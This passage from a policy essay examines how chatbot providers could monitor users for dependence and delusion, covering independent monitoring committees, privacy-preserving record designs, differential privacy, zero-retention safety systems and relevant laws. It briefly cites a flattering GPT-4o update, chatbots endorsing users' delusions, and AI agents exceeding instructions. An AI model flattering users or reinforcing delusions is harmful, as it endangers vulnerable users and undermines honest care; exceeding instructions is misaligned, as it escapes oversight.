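An independent statistician would have direct access to the session scores and prepare the reports. The open part would give the number of users in each group, how many had left or answered surveys, and whether the judge model still agreed with human ratings on its reference items. The closed part would compare dependence, delusion, isolation and crises between groups, along with benefits such as reduced loneliness. It would also show results for teenagers, new users and the heaviest users. Members would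 rarely need to read anyone's conversations.

Trial committees may meet only once a year if the risk is low, but delays matter more with a chatbot because it reaches far more people. In the hormone trial, eight weeks passed between the first sign that a boundary had been crossed and the board's meeting. At the trial's rate of 19 extra events per 10,000 women a year, the delay would have meant two or three extra events among the 8,506 women assigned to the pill. A chatbot that did harm at the same rate among a billion users would cause about 290,000 extra events in eight weeks.

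The committee could meet monthly for three months after a major release and quarterly after that, with an extra meeting within two days if a harm boundary is crossed. Monthly meetings help only with outcomes that appear quickly. If the main outcome is a change in dependence after eight weeks, the committee can't learn anything about it in week four, and each extra look at other outcomes requires stricter boundaries for those outcomes.

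The FDA warns that a committee may help little in a short trial, because everyone may have received the treatment before the committee can meet. The agency suggests planned pauses, for example before raising the dose. A provider could do the same by giving a new feature to 0.1% of users, then waiting for the committee's advice before giving it to 1%. With a billion users, 0.1% is a million people, so the first stage would be large enough to detect many harms.

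"Stop" could mean several things, depending on what the committee found.

| Finding | Possible recommendation |
|---|---|
| Dependence rises only among users with memory | Pause memory across sessions |
| A new model endorses more delusions | Withdraw it and restore the previous version |
| Teenagers do worse but adults do not | Turn the feature off for teenagers |
| Harm occurs mainly after hours of daily use | Turn break reminders on by default |
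| Early results are worrying but unclear | Keep the feature from new users until more data arrive |

Stopping can also hurt people. A user who has confided in a chatbot for a year may be distressed if it suddenly forgets everything, so the committee should consider recommending advance notice or a gradual change unless the danger is urgent.

Staff would still need the power to withdraw a dangerous update at once, as OpenAI did. The committee could then advise on whether the update was safe to restore.

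### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike a trial, a chatbot may run indefinitely, and a committee monitoring it would then have to review one release after another. If the committee tested 12 independent releases a year for harm, with a 5% false-positive rate for each, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false finding a year even if every release were harmless. Its members might also grow friendly with the company's staff.

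The FDA accepts committees that oversee a whole series of related trials. A provider could follow this model by treating each release as a separate comparison with its own end date, and using an e-process for features that stay in place indefinitely. Committee members could serve fixed terms of, say, three years. These arrangements don't remove the false findings, but the committee can ask for a second analysis, as the hormone trial's statisticians did, before it recommends a costly step.

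Chatbots often lack a control group as well. According to the FDA, a committee can still be useful in a trial with only one group, which researchers may compare with past patients. For a chatbot, a comparison with past users would be weak evidence of cause. A provider can get stronger evidence about a feature, such as memory or a new voice, by withholding it from a random group of users. But no provider can randomly keep people from using chatbots at all, since they can open a competitor's app. A committee would therefore learn much more about the effects of changes to the product than about the effects of the product itself.

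The lack of consent is a more serious objection. Women in the hormone trial agreed to take part and heard about new risks as the trial went on. People who use a chatbot may not know that they are in an experiment. However, US rules require a monitoring committee only for emergency research without consent, so a lack of consent is a reason for more oversight. A committee doesn't make up for missing consent, but it could insist that the provider tell users about risks it has found.

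The provider could also recruit volunteers for long-term studies. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it planned to let some users opt in to early testing. But volunteers may differ from other users. For example, someone experiencing a delusion may be less likely to sign up.

The hardest problem is that the company owns the data and can ignore the advice. Trial sponsors can reject advice too, but they must answer to a regulator. Under FDA rules, a sponsor must investigate a committee's safety recommendation and report it if the drug may well have caused a serious unexpected harm. The FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial. The hormone trial was an easy case because its sponsor, a government institute, didn't sell the pills.

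A company could limit its own discretion to some extent. Its charter could require a recommended pause to take effect within 48 hours unless the board of directors rejects it in writing, and require the company to publish both the recommendation and its reply. The company could also set members' fees in advance and announce the reasons for any dismissal. It could still rewrite the charter, but only publicly.

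Control of the data is harder to fix. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) warn in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality if the incentives are wrong, and that independent monitors need both funding and access. They add that offering companies full confidentiality can create a conflict between commercial interests and public safety. A trial keeps its interim results secret to avoid bias. Once the comparison ends, that reason no longer applies, so a chatbot committee should be free to publish the results.

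Keeping the results secret during the comparison would also be difficult, since product teams are used to watching results as they arrive. The FDA allows a separate safety team to see harms by treatment group as long as it doesn't see whether the treatment works. A provider could similarly let its safety staff see reports of crises every day while withholding the comparison's results from the team that wants to launch the feature.

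### Comparing existing bodies

OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) described it as an independent committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora's chief executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony, and none of the four was a clinician or a biostatistician.

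| Body | Independence | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring committee | Outside the sponsor, which pays it | Results by group, from an independent statistician | Advises the sponsor |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (2024) | Part of the company's board | Briefings from company leaders and reports on monitoring after release | Can delay a release |
| UK and US AI safety institutes (2024) | Government | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Depends on companies' cooperation |
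| Youth AI Safety Institute | Part of an advocacy group that OpenAI helps fund | Its own test accounts | Publicity |

OpenAI's committee has more formal power than a trial committee, because it can delay a release rather than just advise against it. But its members sit on the board of the company whose products they review, and company leaders brief them on the safety tests. An independent statistician would make it harder for those leaders to leave out an awkward result, even by accident.

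The committee existed when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. Its briefings covered "major model releases", but OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so the update may never have reached the committee. OpenAI has since concluded that no launch is small. It promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good, but its announced changes did not include an outside committee to review comparative results.

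It is unclear whether anyone has formally proposed or tried a data monitoring committee for a consumer chatbot, and a company could have set one up without announcing it. Stein and colleagues make four recommendations to governments, including incident reporting and requests for usage data, but none is for a standing committee of this kind. Dolin and colleagues call for statistically valid monitoring of medical AI but leave out language models because they consider monitoring even simpler prediction software an unsolved problem. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

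## What do privacy and the law allow?

A committee can do most of its work with aggregate results, but helping one person requires a record of that person. A drift monitor has to keep some information about each user for months, whereas a classifier that checks a single message can discard it a second later.

Linking sessions also creates information the user never provided. Suppose someone asks about sleeping pills in March, divorce lawyers in May and cheap rooms in June. Each question is ordinary, but anyone who reads them in order can guess that a marriage is ending and that the person may be struggling. A dependence score goes further because it is a conclusion about the user's health, and it may be wrong.

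Other people may then get hold of the record. In 2020, a hacker with notes stolen from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from the patients. The theft affected about 33,000 people. Courts can also demand records. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. The order lasted until September and did not affect business customers whose messages OpenAI never stored. The court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

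*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), argues that conversations with AI deserve protection like that given to talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for automated monitoring of serious risks. But no system can detect behavior over time without keeping some record, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade site. The provider can choose how much to keep, where to store it and who can read it.

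### What to keep, and where

| Design | What remains | Where, and for how long | Who can read it | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Every message | Provider's servers, for months | Authorized staff, courts, thieves | Limit the damage from a leak |
| Short notes | A few sentences on serious events | Provider's servers, for weeks or months | The same people, and the chatbot | Show a small change in level |
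| Running number | A CUSUM total and a baseline | Provider's servers, while monitoring lasts | The same people | Explain why the user changed |
| On-device scores | A score for each session | User's phone, until the user deletes them | Anyone who can unlock the phone | Alert anyone else |
| Private group statistics | Totals with random noise added | Anywhere, indefinitely | Anyone | Identify who needs help |

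To continue Tom's chart, the provider needs to keep only his current sum, the average and standard deviation of his baseline, and the date of his last session. It can delete each message once the judge model has scored it. A thief who stole this data would learn nothing about what Tom had written, but could still tell from a sum of 5.8 next to his name that a company thinks he is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

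Deleting the messages also makes the alarm harder to interpret, because a reviewer who has only the number can't tell whether the change in Tom is harmful. And when the provider replaces the judge model, it can't rescore his baseline with the new one. Scoring reference items with both judges would show only how they differ on average, not how they differ on Tom's way of writing.

A provider could keep transcripts for 30 days and the running number for longer. When the number triggers an alarm, a reviewer could ask Tom's permission to read the last month. This works better for fast drift. With one session a day, a CUSUM can need two months to detect a slow rise, and by then the transcripts from the first month of the drift would have been deleted. The reviewer could see how the chatbot talks to Tom now but would have no earlier transcripts to compare.

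Scoring on the user's own device keeps the long record away from the provider. With most chatbots, the provider still receives every message, because the chatbot runs on its servers. The scoring would need a model small enough to run on a phone. In April 2026, OpenAI released a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for a related task, finding and masking personal details in text. Masking would not make a drift record harmless, since "my sister thinks I've stopped sleeping" is sensitive even without the sister's name.

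A record on a phone also covers only that phone, so half the sessions may be missing if the user talks to the same chatbot on a laptop. If the user has a controlling partner, that partner may be the person most likely to read the record, and may be more dangerous to the user than the provider is.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. The provider adds random noise to the result so that replacing one person's data with someone else's would hardly change the chance of publishing any particular answer. If Maria is one of the users, then for every possible report

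P(report with Maria's data) ≤ e^ε × P(report with someone else's data)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, no report can be more than 1.65 times as likely with Maria's data as with another person's.

Suppose 1,200 users triggered an alarm this week. Replacing one person can change that count by at most 1. The provider can therefore get ε = 0.5 by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The published count will typically be off by about 3, which makes no practical difference.

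Averages work the same way. If dependence scores run from 0 to 10, replacing one of 10,000 users changes the average by at most 0.001, and the noise will typically be about 0.003. If the standard deviation between users is 2, the sampling error is 0.02. With only 100 users, the noise grows to 0.28, more than the sampling error of 0.2. Reports are therefore least useful for small groups, such as teenagers who use a less common language.

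The same limit makes differential privacy useless for deciding whether Maria needs help. The example detector in the discussion of false alarms had a likelihood ratio of 90, but with ε = 0.5 no output can have a ratio above 1.65. If one user in 1,000 is in trouble, an alarm about Maria would raise the probability that she is in trouble from 0.1% to at most 0.165%. A ratio of 90 would require an ε of at least 4.5, and the output would then reveal much of what the noise was supposed to hide.

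Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because their values of ε add up. A year of weekly reports at 0.5 each gives a total of 26, which is almost no protection. The provider could instead divide a total of 0.5 among the 52 reports, much as alpha spending divides a permitted error rate among interim looks. The typical error in each weekly count would then be about 150, which is tolerable for a count of 1,200 but not for a count of 40 people in an unusual kind of crisis.

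The strength of the guarantee also depends on what the provider counts as one person's data. If it protects a single session, someone with 300 sessions gets 300 times the ε. For relationships that last months, the guarantee has to cover all of a user's sessions together.

### When a summary leaks

Providers also publish or circulate summaries of what groups of users talk about, and these can quote someone by accident. In *CanaryBench*, Deep Mehta (2026) of Adobe tested how easily this happens by creating 3,000 artificial conversations and planting fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in them. Software then sorted the conversations into 54 groups by topic and wrote a summary of each group, with examples from its conversations.

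Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had a summary that repeated at least one, though only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked. Any one person's chance of exposure was therefore small, but in a real system, a leak could put someone's email address in a summary about anxiety medication.

Mehta then withheld every group with fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. No planted strings leaked from the remaining 32 groups, but the deletion rules included patterns for those strings, which weakens this evidence. Mehta also tested the two defenses only together, so we can't tell how much the minimum group size contributed. As Mehta notes, such rules miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or number, so they wouldn't delete "the only vet in the village."

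The minimum is 25 conversations, which one lonely user could have in a week. A provider that studies long relationships would need to require 25 different people. Even then, it would lose the 22 small groups that Mehta's rule withheld, and a new kind of delusion might first appear in a group that small.

A minimum group size can't protect notes that are each about one person. Providers can at least leave quotations out of those notes, which Mehta also recommends for group summaries.

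### Two answers for business customers

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to detect patterns across sessions for customers whose data they had promised not to keep. Under zero data retention, a provider deletes a business customer's prompts and the model's replies as soon as it has processed them. The provider's safety software can check each exchange but can't connect it with exchanges from other days.

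Anthropic stopped promising zero retention for its strongest models. From June 2026, it kept prompts and replies from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. The company predicted that customers would dislike this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged "real risks to our business success" but called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

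In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges without OpenAI's staff seeing the content. The content stays in storage the customer controls or, in a second version, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

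The system began reaching customers in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep it for at least 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are.

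Software can't normally analyze text that it can't decrypt, so privacy depends on where the decryption happens and who can watch. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation as tools for safeguards that preserve privacy. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. After an update, outsiders who trusted the old program have to examine the new one.

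OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for people to review, because US law requires it to report them. Under its later rules for developers, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. It can then keep the content in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. An appendix to the technical paper on Private Safety Processing describes this arrangement further. OpenAI can also keep flagged content and have people read it if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

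Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that can keep the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated software analyzes a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. *Covered Models*, updated for the models of November 9, 2026, still keeps the 30-day minimum as the default but offers some customers zero retention until the new system reaches them.

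The two companies therefore ended up with similar policies. Both rely on a record that lasts about 30 days, and both now offer to let the customer hold it.

### Would this work for a private user?

Anthropic's system looks for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and OpenAI's looks for misuse and for AI agents that exceed their instructions. Neither was built to detect dependence or delusion. Axios also reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover OpenAI's consumer plans, whose data settings stayed the same.

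A system that saves only flagged and sampled exchanges would be poor at finding gradual drift, because no single exchange would be flagged. If it sampled one exchange in 100, it would save only three or four from nine of Tom's 40-reply sessions. A running number computed from every session would detect drift much better and take up less space.

The customer's role is harder to copy for private users. OpenAI's staff can't read the exchange that triggered an alert, so the design moves the second check to the customer. A bank, for example, has security staff who can read the exchange and decide whether the alarm was false. A private user has no such staff, and if the user holds the only key, nobody else can check an alert that the user may be deluded.

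When someone confides in a chatbot at work, the customer is their employer. The company may reasonably receive alerts about misuse of its software, but an alert that an employee seems increasingly dependent or suicidal would reveal to a manager something the employee may have told nobody else.

### Laws that require detection

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

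From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without personal information, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar duty to detect suicidal thoughts since November 2025.

The California law defines the product by its long relationships with users, but a single message triggers the duty to refer. An operator can comply with a classifier that checks each message separately and doesn't store it. The law doesn't require a baseline, a running total or a check for dependence.

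China's draft rules on human-like AI services, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, go further. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly raises suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would have to protect users' privacy while assessing dependence, but the draft doesn't specify how much history they may keep for this purpose.

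More US states have followed California. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states during 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. Most of this legislation addresses emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the new laws include provisions for minors.

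JCOTS sees no useful policy distinction between "AI companions" and general chatbots that people use for companionship, since the same technology and design features cause the risks in both. It recommends regulating those features rather than content, and setting defaults that respect users' privacy. This approach favors limits on behavior such as begging users not to leave, which a regulator can test for without following anyone over time.

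### Laws that limit it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. A dependence score can fall under this ban even if the user never mentioned an illness. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that data that reveal a sensitive fact only by inference get the same protection. The data in that case included the name of a person's partner, which could reveal the person's sexual orientation.

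The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another allows a company to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. This might cover an unconscious user, but would rarely cover someone who has gradually become more isolated over several months.

Following a user's scores over time is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as health or behavior. People have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. A gentler reply probably doesn't affect a user that significantly, but a ban or a police referral could. Companies must also collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

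The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. It bans this at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. The European Commission's guidelines treat the analysis of written text as outside the definition, so a provider could score what someone writes in a chat without triggering these rules. The rules would cover scoring how shaky someone sounds in a voice call, because a person's voice, like their way of typing, is biometric.

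The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers clinics, insurers and their contractors, but usually not what people write to a consumer chatbot. Some states fill part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent to collect more than is needed to provide the service. Illinois bars licensed therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states in therapy.

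### Where the duties conflict

Laws like California's conflict little with privacy, because a company can watch for suicidal messages and keep almost no data. For the same reason, a company can't use such a law to justify months of tracking. A duty to assess dependence conflicts more, because nobody can judge dependence from one message. To assess it better, a company needs more of the user's history and creates more health data.

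The GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires, but the obligation must come from the EU or one of its member states. A company therefore can't use a Californian or Chinese law to justify this monitoring in Europe.

Human review causes a second conflict. Having a person check each serious alarm protects users from automated mistakes, and the GDPR encourages it for decisions with significant effects. But the reviewer has to read private messages, which Private Safety Processing is designed to avoid. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, so European companies have a particular reason to prefer the version without human readers, even though it leaves fewer people to correct a false alarm.

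Deletion also complicates monitoring. If a user deletes a year of chats, the right to erasure would normally extend to the scores the company derived from them. This is appropriate for someone who regrets confiding in a chatbot, but if a user deletes everything at the start of each crisis, it resets the CUSUM to zero when monitoring is most needed.

Extra protection for minors also requires companies to check or estimate everyone's age, so they learn more about adults as well.

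### Opt-in, a dashboard or monitoring by default

Opt-in monitoring fits European law best and respects people who don't want to be monitored, but those who need it may not choose it. Suppose 1,000 users are in trouble, 10% of them have opted in, and the monitor detects 90% of those it covers. It would find 90 people. Monitoring everyone would find up to 900, or 450 if half of them kept quiet because they were being monitored. The case for opt-in therefore depends more on people's right to decide, and on how well they respond to help they have asked for, than on how many people it finds.

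A user could opt in to monitoring while well and choose how the company should respond if they became ill, but a company in Europe couldn't hold them to that choice. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. A user who becomes convinced that the monitor is part of a conspiracy can switch it off. Opt-in monitoring misses some people who leave because they have become ill, as well as those who never saw a reason to join.

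A dashboard would show users their own trend, for example that they now talk to the chatbot for 14 hours a week instead of 5, mostly after midnight, and mention friends half as often. Nobody else has to see it, and the calculation could run on the user's device. The GDPR gives people a right to see personal data that a company holds about them, including inferred scores, so a provider that keeps a secret dependence score may have to disclose it anyway.

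The user also knows things that the score can't include. A novelist with a deadline can explain a rise in late-night sessions, and a widow may recognize that she has stopped calling her sister. A dashboard is therefore a good way to handle uncertain alarms, since a false one takes the user only a moment to dismiss. But it doesn't help people who never open it or who misread it. Someone with mania may be proud of 14 hours a week, and a user with a delusion may ask the chatbot what the chart means. If the chatbot has been agreeing with the delusion, it is unlikely to challenge it in its answer. A score labeled "dependence" could also worry people who are fine, so it would be safer to show plain facts about hours and topics than a diagnosis.

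Monitoring by default reaches people who would never opt in or open a dashboard. It still misses anyone who uses several accounts, switches to a competitor or runs a model on their own computer, and anyone who keeps quiet because they know they are being monitored. People who distrust companies or the police, often with reason, probably keep quiet more often than others. Monitoring that infers users' health conditions without their explicit consent may also be illegal in Europe.

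A provider can combine these approaches. By default, it could check single messages for emergencies, publish differentially private statistics, and score the AI's replies to correct the chatbot. Scoring replies still needs care if the provider links the scores to an account, because a user whose chatbot keeps recommending hotlines has probably talked about suicide. The provider could also offer each user a private view of their own trend. It could keep a long record of the user's behavior, or contact anyone else about slow drift, only with the user's explicit consent.

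Under that arrangement, the provider would still miss a user who never opts in, never writes anything alarming and slowly withdraws from other people while the chatbot behaves well. To find that person, the provider would need to keep the long record they had not agreed to.
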